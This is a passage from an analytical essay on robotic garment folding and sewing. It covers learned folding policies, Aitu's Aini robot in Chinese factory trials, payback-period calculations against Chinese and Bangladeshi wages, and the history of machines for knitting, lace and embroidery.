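*ALOE* (2026) describes a typical set-up for folding a T-shirt. The policy receives pictures from three cameras, one on each wrist and one on the robot's head, along with 32 readings of the robot's posture and a written instruction to fold the shirt. At each step it outputs 14 numbers, which control the two arms and their grippers. It plans 50 steps ahead, carries out five, then takes new pictures and plans again. This is closed-loop control, as in FIGARO, but no engineer has programmed the robot to follow an edge.

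To produce the examples, a person usually steers the robot through the job by remote control, 150 times in this case. The computer stores what the robot sensed at each moment, *o*ᵢ, and what the operator made it do, *a*ᵢ. In the simplest kind of training, it then adjusts the constants *θ* of the policy *π* to make

Σ |*π*_θ(*o*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ|²

as small as possible, so that the robot moves as the operator did in similar situations. This goes wrong when there are two good ways to do something. If half the demonstrations start with the left sleeve and half with the right, the movement with the smallest average error is to reach for the middle. Many newer policies therefore learn the whole range of movements that people made and pick one of them.

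Copying also covers only the situations in the demonstrations. A small error can leave the shirt in a state that no operator had to deal with, and the robot's next movement is then likely to be worse. Engineers respond by letting the robot practise and scoring the results, which is called reinforcement learning. The scoring in *ALOE* penalises closing the gripper on nothing, grabbing several layers at once, shaking the shirt repeatedly, and folding it before it is flat.

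*Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a policy of this kind that came first among 62 teams in the simulation round of a garment-folding competition and second in the final with real robots. The network that chooses the movements also predicts whether the attempt will succeed. The software uses these predictions to choose between possible movements and to detect failures as they happen. Larchenko built the system under time pressure and says the report can't show which parts of the system were necessary.

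Detecting failures seems to help a lot. *FoldBack* (Zhuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that checks each grasp, moves the arm back if the cloth has slipped, and tries again at a different spot. It folded 33 real garments with 75.2% success, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method. The two methods may differ in other ways, so retrying may not explain the whole gain. But a large gain from retrying is plausible, given how much a single retry helps an automatic line.

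It is less clear whether robots need a sense of touch. A visitor to the American company Physical Intelligence, interviewed in Scientific American, was surprised that its robots could insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras. FIGARO needed a tension sensor because the feed dogs pulled on the cloth it held. A robot that only lays cloth down has less need for one.

Learned policies also copy the operators' pace. *WARP-RM* (2026), which is about choosing good training data, sorts demonstrations of T-shirt folding by whether they took up to 60, 90 or 120 seconds, since the longer ones contain more hesitation and more mistakes that the operator had to correct. Its measure of speed counts failures too. If a robot succeeds with probability *p*, takes *t* seconds when it succeeds, and uses up the full 240 seconds when it fails, it completes

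3,600 · *p* / (*p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · 240)

folds an hour. A robot that takes 100 seconds per fold and succeeds 90% of the time completes 28 an hour rather than 36. Even this leaves out the time a person spends resetting the shirt between trials.

### Laundry folding since 2010

In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a two-armed robot to fold towels it had not handled before. It folded all 50 towels in their test but took about 25 minutes for each. The robot used software the researchers had written to look for the towel's corners from several angles, rather than a learned policy of the kind used today.

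By 2022, a team from Berkeley and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had developed SpeedFolding, a learning robot that folded 30 to 40 crumpled garments an hour with 93% success. Earlier systems had managed three to six an hour, according to Michigan Public (2022). Companies that tried to sell folding machines in those years did badly. The maker of Laundroid, a $16,000 Japanese machine, filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and FoldiMate appeared at several trade shows but never reached customers, according to Ifeng Technology's (2026) summary of a Business Insider report.

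The next gains were in reliability over long runs. The American company Dyna Robotics had its DYNA-1 system fold more than 800 napkins in 24 hours without help. The company reported a success rate of 99.4% and a speed 60% of a person's, according to The European's *Robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours*. By these figures, a person would need about 65 seconds to fold a napkin, which is slow unless the fold was elaborate. The 60% may come from a different measurement or from a comparison with a slow worker. Dyna's robots now run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries, according to the German technology site heise.

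In late 2026, the French company Gobano Robotics reported that its robot had worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, picking white towels from a heap and folding them (DeGeurin, 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels*). The company gives a success rate of 99.5% and a speed of 68% of a human worker's, which would make the robot's output over the shift equal to about 12 hours of a worker's output.

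Clothes have more complicated shapes than towels and napkins, which are flat rectangles. The best results with clothes come from Memo, a wheeled home robot made by the American company Sunday. In July 2026, Sunday published a test of 785 folds in homes where Memo had never been, with no retraining for each home. Memo succeeded 99.1% of the time and took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, according to humanoid.guide's *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026). Three of the seven failures were with leggings and blouses, which made up only 9% of the attempts. Three failures are too few to prove much, but one would expect stretchy and flimsy garments to be harder to fold.

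Sunday collected most of its training data without robots. It paid more than 2,000 people in about 500 homes to do chores while wearing gloves that recorded their hands, then refined the policy in its laboratory. Sunday ran more than 4,400 hours of tests with over 2,000 garments before sending Memo to customers.

Memo then spent several weeks of autumn 2026 in 20 customers' homes, where it handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions. Zhou (2026), in *Nearly 2,000 Garments Folded*, reports that it worked without remote control 99.8% of the time and had no hardware failures. At its median speed in July, 1,860 garments would take about 69 hours, so people would have controlled it remotely for only about eight minutes. The 99.8% is a share of working time, so it does not measure how many garments were badly folded.

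| System | Material | Success | Speed | Longest reported run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2010 | Towels | 50 of 50 | About 25 minutes each | – |
| SpeedFolding, 2022 | Mixed garments | 93% | 30 to 40 an hour | – |
| DYNA-1 | Napkins | 99.4% | About 33 an hour | 24 hours |
| Memo, July 2026 | Nine types of garment | 99.1% | About 27 an hour | – |
| Gobano, late 2026 | White towels | 99.5% | 68% of a worker's | 18 hours |

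Apart from the university results, these figures come from the companies themselves. Speed appears to have hardly improved since 2022. Memo is a little slower than SpeedFolding was, though its job is harder because it takes garments from baskets and floors in unfamiliar rooms. But the failure rate has fallen from 7% to about 1%.

Home robots are still slower than people. A dry cleaner quoted by Michigan Public estimated that a person folds an average load in about 20 minutes. Isaac 0, a stationary folding robot from Weave Robotics, takes 30 to 90 minutes, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026). Ifeng Technology noted in August that some home robots needed several minutes to fold one garment and could fail on unfamiliar types.

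Reliable folding has also not yet made robots reliable at housework in general. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Helix 2.5, a policy from the American company Figure, succeeded at 56% of its tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. Its success rate at making beds, which also involves handling cloth, was 67%. Memo reached 99.1% after Sunday concentrated its laboratory work on one chore.

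A robot can handle far more laundry if a separate machine does the folding. VELUM, from the Munich company Sewts, only lays towels and sheets into an ordinary industrial folding machine. The International Federation of Robotics' *Intelligent robots for commercial laundries* (2023) reports that VELUM handles 500 to 600 pieces an hour. That is 15 to 20 times as many as DYNA-1 folds with its own arms. Aitu's sewing robots divide the work in the same way.

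### From folding to sewing

Folding tolerates larger errors than sewing. A shirt with one sleeve folded 2 cm out of place can still be put away, and a robot that folds it badly can shake it out and start again. The roboticist Ayanna Howard, cited by Ifeng Technology, points out that dropping a garment usually does no damage. A seam, however, has to be accurate to within a few millimetres at most, and correcting it means unpicking the thread.

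The usual folding tests also barely measure accuracy. *χ₀* (2026) counts a T-shirt as a success if the robot places it, fully folded, in the centre of the table within 180 seconds. *RoboFolDeX* (2026), a benchmark with over 2,000 hours of robot recordings, adds a neatness score from 0 to 5 because policies with similar success rates can leave clothes in very different states. Human raters gave Memo's folds an average of 4.72 out of 5 stars, but even a neat fold can be a centimetre off.

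A sewing robot has some advantages over a home robot. Its fabric panels come flat, in known shapes, in the same place and under constant light, and it may handle the same shape thousands of times. Its policy therefore has to cope with much less variety, but it must be more precise.

### Aitu's robot and its training

Aitu has gone furthest in applying learned policies to sewing. It belongs to Jack Technology, a Chinese company that has sold more industrial sewing machines than any other for 16 years, according to *The Assembly Line Abandoned by the “Post-2000s” Is Betting on Robots* (Yi, 2026). Aitu showed a prototype in 2025 and launched the finished robot, Aini, together with a complete robot production line, in the city of Zhoukou on 28 October 2026 (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026).

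Aini has a humanoid upper body, two arms and a wheeled base. Its human proportions let it use tables and machines that factories already have. Its grippers have two or three fingers. A pair of robot hands that Aitu bought from a leading brand, for a guessing game with visitors at a trade fair, wore out in a day. Lou Lingtong, one of Aitu's managers, says in Wang (2026), *Robots Can Now Run a Sewing Machine*, that hands and legs would at least have doubled the cost.

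The robot has four cameras, and its software checks their pictures for problems 60 times a second, according to an Aitu publicity article, *Aitu Launches the Aini Robot* (2026). Touch sensors in the grippers respond within about a thousandth of a second. The checking rate doesn't measure how quickly Aini reacts, since frequent pictures can still arrive late, but computing speed is no longer the obstacle it was for FIGARO.

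Aitu says it trained its 5-billion-parameter policy on about 100,000 hours of sewing data. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to produce that much, and the dataset is about 50 times the size of *RoboFolDeX*. Yi reports that Aitu spent four years collecting data from real production. The fashion company Peacebird, one of Aitu's customers, has its sample makers wear recording devices to provide more training data. It is unclear how much of the 100,000 hours shows robots rather than people. Recordings of people are less direct training data because a robot's grippers differ from human hands.

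Lou considers this data Aitu's main advantage over general robot companies, which could build equal or better hardware. Ruan Jixiang, Jack's founder, told Yi that Jack had first tried to work with two such companies, AgiBot and X Square Robot, but found a large gap between general robot technology and what sewing requires. Both men have a commercial interest in making this case, but Sunday's experience with laundry also suggests that specialized data matters, since it too required a lot of practice on one kind of task.

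### How well and how fast it works

In July 2026, Aitu reported that its robots separated single plies with 97% success, and that more than 98% of the sewing that followed met quality standards. These figures, which Lou repeated in August, applied to one type of product in one fabric. At the time, the robots loaded and unloaded template sewing machines, positioned cloth for pocket setters, and placed panels in fusing presses, which bond a stiff lining to the cloth. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the robots as in production trials at several manufacturers.

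The most detailed results come from one of these, Chenfeng, where Aini works on shirt collars, cuffs, patch pockets, buttonholes and buttons. In November, Yi reported an overall success rate of 90 to 96%, alignment to within 0.5 mm, and a relative speed of 40 to 96%, depending on the operation. Ruan reported 93 to 99% for grasping ordinary fabrics.

Aini's alignment is no better than FIGARO's, but Aini takes its panels from a stack and handles several kinds of part, while FIGARO started with a single panel already on the table.

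A success rate of 90 to 96% per operation is still low for a factory. If shirts go through all five operations and failures are independent, 59 to 82% of them will be finished without a failure. The Siemens robot that sewed stiffened denim succeeded 90% of the time, so Aini does at least as well with untreated cloth, though on flatter and simpler work.

Estimates of its speed vary widely:

| Date | Relative speed | Work | Who gave the figure |
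|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18–19% | Demonstration | Lou, in August 2026 |
| August 2026 | 35–40% | Robot running at full speed | Lou |
| 28 October 2026 | 139% | Polo-shirt plackets, in a contest | Aitu |
| November 2026 | 40–96% | Five shirt operations at Chenfeng | Yi, from the production trial |
| November and December 2026 | 50–70% | Cuffs at Peacebird | Aitu's chief executive, then a Peacebird director |

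In the contest at the October launch, Aini finished 25 plackets (the buttoned openings at the neck) in 16 minutes 42 seconds, while an experienced worker finished 18. Aitu chose the task and the occasion, and a fault that occurs once an hour would probably not appear in such a short contest. The factory figures from the following weeks are a better guide. Of these, the 50 to 70% is the most credible because both the seller and a customer reported it.

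The robots have clearly become faster since 2025, but the table doesn't show a steady rate of improvement. The work changed from one figure to the next, and at Chenfeng the fastest operation ran at more than twice the relative speed of the slowest.

### The cuffs at Peacebird

Peacebird uses Aini robots in its own factory in Ningbo. Ye watched one there on 18 November and described it in *Robot Tailors Arrive at a Fashion Factory* (2026). Two stacks of rectangular panels in different materials lay in front of the robot. It gripped a thin panel, turned, and laid it on an automatic sewing machine. The panel was slightly out of position, so the robot nudged it to the left with the tip of its gripper. The sewing machine then detected the panel and drew it in, while the robot turned back for the second panel.

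The panels had two red spots to help the robot position them. The Japanese blazer plant of 1990 also used marks, though invisible ones. A person or machine has to apply such marks, and visible ones have to end up inside the seam or come off later.

The robot is slow partly because it lays down a panel and then waits for the machine to finish sewing before it fetches the next, a delay that has little to do with dexterity. Zhang Hanwen, Aitu's chief executive, wants handling and sewing to overlap, so that each cycle would take only as long as the longer of the two. If handling took 60 seconds and sewing 30, for example, the cycle would fall from 90 seconds to 60, and a robot working at 60% of a worker's speed would reach 90%. The gain would be smaller if handling took up nearly all of the cycle.

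Zhang also says that a robot working around the clock produces as much in a day as two or three workers (Zhu, He and Xu, 2026, *Skilful Robots Go to Work Together*). At 50 to 70% of a worker's speed, a robot does in 24 hours what a worker does in 12 to 17 hours, or one and a half to two eight-hour shifts. To match three workers, it would have to work as fast as a worker does.

The report that six robots at Peacebird could process 1,800 down jackets a day is almost certainly a misunderstanding. China Blue News, from a Zhejiang broadcaster, gave the figure in *An AI Tailor's First Day at Work* (2026), and a photo caption by Zhu and He (2026) repeated it. But Zhu, He and Xu say the robots were sewing the cuffs of down jackets, at a minute and a half per cuff. At that speed, six robots make 240 cuffs an hour, or 1,800 in seven and a half hours, about one working shift. The figure could also mean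 both cuffs for 1,800 jackets, which would take 15 hours.

The figure can't refer to whole jackets, because even if the six robots worked for 24 hours, they would have less than five minutes for each jacket, about enough for three cuffs. A down jacket also has a zip, and the robots don't yet attempt the operations Peacebird considers most difficult, which include sewing in zips.

Ye counts eight robots and the other reports count six, so perhaps two were not in production. Ye calls the project a small-scale validation, which Peacebird wants to complete before it decides how fast to expand. Even so, this is the first group of sewing robots to work in a clothing factory in Zhejiang, a centre of the Chinese clothing industry.

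### The shirt line at Shengtai

The clothing manufacturer Shengtai has the complete line that Aitu launched in October. An automatic station cuts and sorts the panels, conveyors carry them in small batches, seven Aini robots sew five parts of the shirt, and cameras inspect the parts. Aitu says the line needs 12 workers instead of 40 for the same output and makes 1,000 plain shirts or 700 patterned ones in 20 hours.

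Aitu also gives an output of 42 shirts per person per day. A thousand shirts a day from 12 people would be 83 each, so the figure of 42 implies about 24 people, probably 12 on each of two ten-hour shifts. If the old figure of 40 workers was also per shift, the reduction in labor is still 70%.

A thousand shirts in 20 hours is one every 72 seconds. With 12 people present, each shirt takes about 14 minutes of human work, down from 48. That is a large reduction, but the line is not unmanned. The seven robots each have 72 seconds per shirt, or about eight and a half minutes of robot time in total. Spread over five parts, that is roughly 100 seconds per part, close to the 90 seconds for a cuff at Peacebird. The numbers are therefore plausible for a line where robots make the parts and people do much of the rest.

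The sewing robots account for only part of the saving. The cutting station went from seven jobs to one, which accounts for 6 of the 28 jobs that disappeared. Conveyors replaced people who carried, counted and bundled the panels, and cameras took over some inspection. The seven robots therefore replaced fewer than 22 workers per shift, perhaps far fewer.

The line resembles the parts section of the Japanese blazer plant, except that Shengtai is a commercial manufacturer rather than a government test site. The figures of 40, 12 and 1,000 all come from Aitu. Shengtai's chairman, Xu Lei, praised the line at the launch, but neither company has published how often the line stops or how many shirts need repair.

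### What people still do

| Work | Who or what does it at these sites |
|---|---|
| Taking one panel from a stack, in fabrics the robot has trained on | Robot |
| Laying and aligning flat panels at a single station | Robot |
| Forming the seam | Automatic sewing machine, as before |
| Setting up a robot, adjusting it and dealing with faults | Technician |
| Mesh, folded edges, zips and three-dimensional seams | Mostly people |

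Aini picks up panels and loads them into an automatic sewing unit. Special ply separation devices could already do this for a few operations, but engineers had to build a new device for each. Aitu can train the same robot to handle cuffs, collars or pockets.

Aini mostly lays the cloth down and leaves the sewing to a template machine or other automatic unit, whereas FIGARO steers cloth under a running needle. Aini's approach makes the robot useful sooner, because it has time to correct an error while the cloth lies still. But it also limits the robot to seams that such machines can sew, most of which are flat.

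Yi lists mesh, folded edges and three-dimensional seams as still hard for Aini. Mesh has little surface to grip, and a folded edge tends to spring open as soon as the gripper lets go. The panels in a three-dimensional seam, such as the one joining a sleeve to the body, can't both lie flat, so there is no single position in which to lay them down.

Wang Pengyu, who heads Peacebird's technology centre, sorts operations into three classes. More than 70% belong to the easiest, class C, which includes cuffs, collars and plackets, while 20 to 30% are in class B and about 10% in class A. The robots work only on class C, and so far they do only a handful of its operations. If they could do all of class C, they could take on most operations in a garment, although the easy ones probably take less time each.

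New styles may be a bigger obstacle than difficult seams. Ruan told Yi that poor generalisation is the greatest problem in using such robots. A policy trained on shirts may not work on trousers or jackets, or even on the same shirt in another fabric. Aitu says in its publicity that a worker can teach Aini a new operation with a simple demonstration and that a change of style needs no new code. Yi found that technicians still do the initial set-up, adjust the settings and handle exceptions. Both accounts could be true, because a robot can learn the outline of a job from one demonstration and still need hours of adjustment before it works at full speed.

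Those hours matter most to a fashion company such as Peacebird, which constantly changes its styles. If a robot takes 90 seconds per cuff and needs four hours of adjustment for a new fabric, the cuffs for an order of 100 jackets would take five hours to sew and almost as long to prepare for. Aitu has published its robots' success rates and speeds, but not how long a changeover takes.

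## What an automatic sewing station must cost to replace a worker

A robot that works at 60% of a person's speed can still be a good purchase if it runs for enough hours and replaces expensive enough labour. The payback period, the time in which savings equal the price of a machine, brings these factors together:

*T* = *P* / (*s* · *h* · *w* − *m*)

Here *T* is the payback period in months, *P* is the price of the robot, and *s* is its speed relative to a worker's, counting only good pieces. The robot works *h* hours for each hour one worker works, so a robot that runs three shifts has an *h* of 3. A worker costs the factory *w* a month, and the robot costs *m* a month to run.

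Multiplying *s* by *h* gives the number of workers whose output the robot matches. Doubling the robot's speed therefore saves as much as doubling its hours or the wage. If the running costs exceed the labour savings, the robot never pays for itself.

### Aitu's robot in a Chinese factory

Aitu sells its sewing robot, Aini, for 308,000 yuan. Yi compares this price with the average income of rural migrants working in Chinese manufacturing in 2025, which was 5,126 yuan a month. A robot that runs for three shifts at 60% of a worker's speed, the middle of the range reported at Peacebird, does the work of 1.8 people. That saves 9,227 yuan a month in wages, so the robot pays for itself in about 33 months if it costs nothing to run.

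At the October launch, Aitu estimated that the robot would pay for itself in two years where labour costs are average and in 18 months where they are high. To pay for itself in two years, the robot has to save about 12,800 yuan a month, the wages of 2.5 people. Ruan, the founder of Aitu's parent company, told Yi that a robot on three shifts could pay for itself within a year. To do that at the average wage, it would have to replace five people, but even a robot as fast as a worker would replace only three, one per shift.

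Employers pay for social insurance, recruitment and training as well as wages. The robot also needs maintenance and technicians' time. The table adds these costs one at a time, on the assumption that insurance and other employment costs add 30% to wages, a year's maintenance costs 10% of the robot's price, and one technician per shift, paid 8,000 yuan a month, looks after six robots.

| Case | Saving per month | Payback period |
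|---|---|---|
| Wages only, one shift | 3,076 yuan | 100 months |
| Wages only, three shifts | 9,227 yuan | 33 months |
| With insurance and other employment costs | 11,995 yuan | 26 months |
| With maintenance too | 9,428 yuan | 33 months |
| With technicians too | 5,428 yuan | 57 months |
| Same costs, but at a worker's full speed | 13,425 yuan | 23 months |

Insurance and maintenance roughly cancel out, but the technicians add two years. The last row is close to Aitu's estimate, so two years would be realistic for a robot as fast as a worker. Ruan expects robots to reach that speed on some mainstream production lines in the first half of 2027.

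Aitu was already giving similar estimates when its robots were slower. In July, Xinhua reported a payback period of about 18 months "at the current level of efficiency". In August, Lou, one of Aitu's managers, told Wang that a robot could replace two or three workers and pay for itself in 18 to 24 months. But he also said that it ran at 35 to 40% of a worker's speed. At that speed, a robot running three shifts does the work of at most 1.2 people. If the price was already 308,000 yuan, the robot would have paid for itself in 18 months only if each worker cost about 14,000 yuan a month, nearly three times the average wage.

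The three-shift calculation also assumes that each worker works eight hours a day for their monthly pay. Lou described garment workers who start at 8 a.m. and finish at 10 p.m. If breaks leave 12 hours of work, a robot running around the clock replaces only two shifts, and the payback period on wages alone rises from 33 months to 50. Time lost to changeovers also lengthens the payback period, which is why Yi expects small factories with irregular orders to take the longest to recover their investment.

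A cheaper robot would help, and prices may be about to fall. TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen robot maker EngineAI puts the cost of a practical general-purpose humanoid at under 100,000 yuan, down from more than a million three years earlier. That is one company's claim, and Yi found that humanoids for industrial work usually sell for 500,000 to 600,000 yuan or more. If Aini cost 100,000 yuan, it would pay for itself in 14 months, even including the cost of the technicians. But falling prices also give factories a reason to wait before buying.

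### The same robot in Bangladesh

On 25 November 2026, a wage board in Bangladesh raised the minimum wage for garment workers by 36%, to 17,000 taka a month (The Express Tribune's *Bangladesh raises minimum wage by 36%*, 2026), or about $138 (AsiaOne's *Bangladesh minimum wage hike misses garment worker demands, sparks fresh protests*, 2026). Employers and workers had agreed that the new rate would apply from 1 December (The Bangladesh Today's *New RMG wage structure to take effect from Dec 1*, 2026).

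At about seven yuan to the dollar, Aini costs $44,000. A robot doing the work of 1.8 people at the new minimum wage would save $248 a month in wages, but maintenance at the rate assumed for China would cost $367 a month, so the robot would never pay for itself. Even without maintenance, it would take almost 15 years. Workers had called for a doubling of the wage, but even then the savings would not quite have covered the maintenance.

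The formula can also be turned around to find the highest price a factory could afford:

*P* = *T* · (*s* · *h* · *w* − *m*)

To pay for itself in two years, ignoring running costs, a robot that does the work of 1.8 people could cost at most about $32,000 in China but only $6,000 in Bangladesh. Experienced operators in Bangladesh earn more than the minimum wage assumed here, but even doubling that wage would raise the limit only to $12,000.

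Aitu nevertheless exports to countries with lower wages than China's. Zhu, He and Xu list Vietnam among its markets and show robots packed for shipment there. It is unclear how many robots the company has sold abroad, and whether the buyers expect to save money or are trying them out.

### Why the worker was such a cheap competitor

An operator needs little equipment. In the late 1980s, an ordinary industrial sewing machine cost $200 to $1,500, according to Hoffman, and a trained operator could use it for many different jobs. Programmable machines cost $2,500 to $7,500, and special-purpose machines for jobs such as stitching collars cost $20,000 to $40,000. Most of these machines still needed their own operator, so each saved only part of a wage.

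In 1981, American clothing firms had average fixed assets of $4,000 per employee, compared with $31,100 in manufacturing as a whole, according to census figures reported by the Office of Technology Assessment. The average workshop making women's dresses had 21 workers. At $4,000 per worker, its buildings and equipment would have been worth about $84,000, a third of the price of the automatic jogging-trouser machine that (TC)² later developed.

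Small firms also had little profit to invest. For most of the three decades before 1987, American clothing firms earned 1 to 2% of sales after tax. A manufacturer that needed more output could hire a contractor for a season instead of buying machines, and could stop placing orders when demand fell. If it bought an expensive machine, it would still have to pay for it in a bad year.

Short production runs made the problem worse. A special-purpose machine might pay for itself on one collar style that a factory made all year, but not if the style changed after a few weeks.

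### Moving the work instead

A manufacturer in a high-wage country could also save on labour by moving production abroad. An automatic machine therefore has to be cheaper than both a worker at home and a worker abroad plus the extra shipping, tariffs and delay. Its payback period should be calculated against the cheaper of the two.

Kurt Salmon Associates estimated around 1980 that a clothing worker cost an average of $12,000 a year in high-wage countries, $2,000 in the main low-wage exporters, and about $600 in China. A machine that replaced one worker and had to pay for itself in two years could therefore cost up to $24,000 in a high-wage country, $4,000 in a low-wage one, and $1,200 in China, which was less than the price of a good sewing machine.

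Moving production abroad was less profitable than the sixfold difference in wages suggests. Labour made up only about a twelfth of a garment's retail price, and importers had to pay for transport and tariffs. The consultants found that low-cost imports were often about 10% cheaper than garments from the best domestic factories, and rarely more than that. In their financial model, equipment costing $17,500 per operator would halve the labour needed and let a manufacturer cut its prices by up to 10% while staying profitable. But the model assumed that someone could build equipment that saved this much labour, which the consultants called "highly speculative".

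Manufacturers could move production abroad without waiting for such equipment. Imports' share of the American clothing market, measured in square yards, more than doubled between 1975 and 1985, to 48%. Reopening a closed sewing room was also expensive. Kurt Salmon Associates cite an estimate that a new American shirt factory would lose $8,000 per operator while its workers learned the job, on top of the cost of the equipment.

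### Was cheap labour the only reason?

Several cases support the argument that sewing stayed manual only because labour was cheap. The jogging-trouser machine lost its buyers when they moved production abroad. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a device that separated plies with jets of air, but the Office of Technology Assessment reports that it went unused because it offered industry no quick payback. According to Hoffman, European firms paid wages 20 to 30% higher than American firms did and had automated more of their sewing.

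Even a fully automatic American factory might not have beaten imports on cost. Hoffman describes an economic model that compared the cost of making clothes in several countries and shipping them to the United States. In the model, American factories with fully automated sewing came close to Chinese costs for most garments but did not undercut them. They would still have delivered faster.

However, cheap labour does not explain why the machines fell short. Kurt Salmon Associates wrote that much of the available equipment did not pay for itself "even at the highest European wage levels", and that this would continue until someone solved the problem of handling limp fabric. High-wage countries then funded large programmes, which produced good machines for particular steps but did not solve the handling problem.

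Textile mills also faced competition from low-wage countries, but they still automated, buying expensive machines that worked well. Hoffman reports that a shuttleless loom in 1982 cost 3.5 times as much as a shuttle loom had in 1950, but mills bought shuttleless looms because they produced so much more. Governments subsidised some of this investment, so the comparison with sewing is imperfect.

Differences in automation between sewn products also suggest that the obstacle is technical. *Robots versus garment workers* (Kastner, 2023) quotes Anton Schumann of the consultancy Gherzi as saying that robots are well established in the production of bedding and technical textiles but not of underwear and shirts. Wages can't explain this, because people who sew sheets don't earn much more than people who sew shirts. Sheets have long straight seams, and factories make them in large quantities.

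Defenders of the wage explanation could argue that cheap foreign labour also discouraged research, and that with more money engineers might have solved the handling problem decades earlier. The potential savings were large. Kurt Salmon Associates counted about 2.7 million clothing and knitwear workers in high-wage countries. At $12,000 each, they cost around $32 billion a year. Cutting that by 1% would have saved $320 million, about 40 times (TC)²'s 1986 budget.

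But no single firm could expect to collect those savings. Most clothing manufacturers were too small to pay for the research, and sewing machine companies sold to customers who wanted cheap, familiar equipment. Spending was therefore low because of the industry's structure as well as foreign wages. The failures of the 1980s show how hard the problem was with the money and computers then available, but they do not rule out that more money could have solved it.

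China offers another test. Its average factory wage is about five times the new Bangladeshi minimum, so the incentive to move production is similar to the one Western firms had around 1980. But a Chinese worker costs only about $11,000 a year, including the employment costs assumed above, while a European or American worker in 1980 cost $12,000, or roughly $50,000 in today's money.

Chinese factories are now trying out robots that can learn to handle different parts, mainly because the machines have improved. Nobody could sell such robots to European factories in 1980 at any price. If wages were the only obstacle, robots should have spread in Europe and America in the 1980s before they spread in China. The Chinese purchases are still small, and some may be early because, as Xinhua reports, the government is promoting humanoid robots in factories.

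Because labour was cheap, firms gave up on some machines that worked and spent little on developing others. But cloth is also hard to handle, so few machines worked well enough to be tried on the market. A better robot raises *s* and a higher wage raises *w*, but raising one helps little if the other is close to zero.

### Missing workers

Chinese clothing firms lack 20 to 30% of the workers they need, according to industry association figures cited by Yi. The average age of China's migrant workers reached 43.3 in 2025, and the share aged 21 to 30 fell from 21.1% to 15.8% in five years. Ruan says new recruits may leave within a month. Lou told Xinhua that far more garment workers retire or leave each year than robots replace.

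When a factory is short of workers, a robot may fill a vacancy instead of replacing someone. The factory then gains the value of the extra garments, which can be more than the wage it would save by replacing a worker. Suppose a worker's monthly output is worth 9,000 yuan after subtracting the cost of materials. A robot that does the work of 1.8 missing people would add 16,200 yuan a month. After the cost of maintenance and technicians, it would pay for itself in about 32 months, compared with 57 months if it replaced existing workers.

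This applies only if the factory has orders it cannot fill. Yi reports that revenue at China's larger clothing firms fell by 12.7% in 2025 and profits by 27.3%, leaving a margin of about 4%. At that margin, a firm with sales of 50 million yuan earns about 2 million, so its entire profit would buy six robots. Some factories may be short of workers while others are short of orders, and part of the worker shortage may be because firms with such low margins cannot afford to offer better pay.

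A shortage of workers can also justify automation where production cannot easily move. Schumann cites orthopaedic garments in Europe, where there are too few certified workers and a start-up is developing robotic sewing cells. A maker of plain T-shirts who cannot find workers in China can still look for them in Vietnam or Bangladesh, although Ruan says young people are leaving the trade there too.

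### Tariffs

In 2025, the United States imposed additional tariffs on clothing from most of the countries that export it, and it has since changed the rates several times. A tariff raises the cost of using a foreign worker by more than the tariff rate, because it applies to the value of the whole garment, including the fabric. If sewing wages make up a tenth of that value, a 20% tariff costs twice as much as those wages.

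For an American buyer, such a tariff would raise the effective cost of a Bangladeshi worker from $138 a month to $414. A robot in the United States that did the work of 1.8 people could then cost about $18,000 and pay for itself in two years, compared with $6,000 without the tariff. Even $18,000 is less than half the price of Aini, and an American factory would also have to pay American wages for the work the robot could not do.

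Renting a robot makes the comparison simpler because there is no purchase price to recover. SoftWear's advertised rent of $5,000 a month would pay 36 Bangladeshi workers at the new minimum wage, or fewer than two operators in the United States who cost $3,000 a month each. The company made a similar case to American manufacturers in 2019, arguing that the country had lost more than 900,000 textile and clothing jobs between 1994 and 2005 and that the sewing workers would not come back (TexData's *Softwear Automation announces 'Sewbots as a Service'*).

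Tariffs are less help to factories in exporting countries. They reduce what a Chinese manufacturer can earn from each garment, and with it the money available for robots. If the rate is higher for China than for Vietnam, a buyer can move the order to Vietnam, which requires no automation. A robot that takes three years to pay for itself is a risky purchase if its savings depend on a tariff that could change within months.

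## Which other handcrafts machines took over and which they did not

Sewers work with limp material and have historically been paid little, so the history of sewing alone is not enough to determine which of the two did more to slow automation. Knitters, lacemakers and basket weavers also worked for little pay with materials that bend, yet machines took over some of their crafts long ago and have hardly touched others.

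### Knitting, lace and embroidery

William Lee built a knitting machine near Nottingham in 1589, more than 250 years before sewing machines began to sell in large numbers. His stocking frame had a separate hooked needle for each loop in a row. The operator laid yarn across all the needles, pushed it down between them to form new loops, and pressed a bar against the hooks to close them, so the old loops could slide off over the new ones. Each loop stayed on its needle until the next one had passed through it, so nobody had to find a loop and pick it up. The first frame had eight needles to the inch, and the next version had 16, fine enough for silk.

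A lacemaker makes lace by winding each thread on its own bobbin and crossing the bobbins over a pillow. John Heathcoat studied the hand movements of a lacemaker in Northamptonshire, and in 1809 he patented a machine that made plain net. The machine kept one set of threads taut and carried the others on thin brass bobbins that swung between them. Guides then shifted the bobbins sideways by one thread space, so that each bobbin wrapped its thread around a taut one as it swung back.

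From 1841, lace machines could make patterns, using the punched cards of the Jacquard loom to control the threads. The German Barmen machine of the 1890s makes perfect copies of simple handmade lace, but only in narrow strips with up to about 120 threads. Machines greatly reduced the number of lacemakers but never entirely replaced handmade lace, according to *Robotic Lacing*, which describes a project that uses three industrial robot arms together to make lace.

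Hand embroiderers stretch cloth in a hoop. Isaak Gröbli's schiffli machine of 1863 similarly held a long piece of cloth taut in a frame while a row of needles made the same stitch in many places at once. By the early twentieth century these machines were 10 to 15 metres wide and had more than 600 needles. Embroidery usually needs only one piece of cloth, so workers don't have to line up panels first, as they must with a template sewing machine.

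Manufacturers also make lace on embroidery machines by embroidering a pattern on a temporary backing and then dissolving the backing, leaving only the thread. Sewbo's water-soluble stiffener is a similar temporary support.

### Crochet

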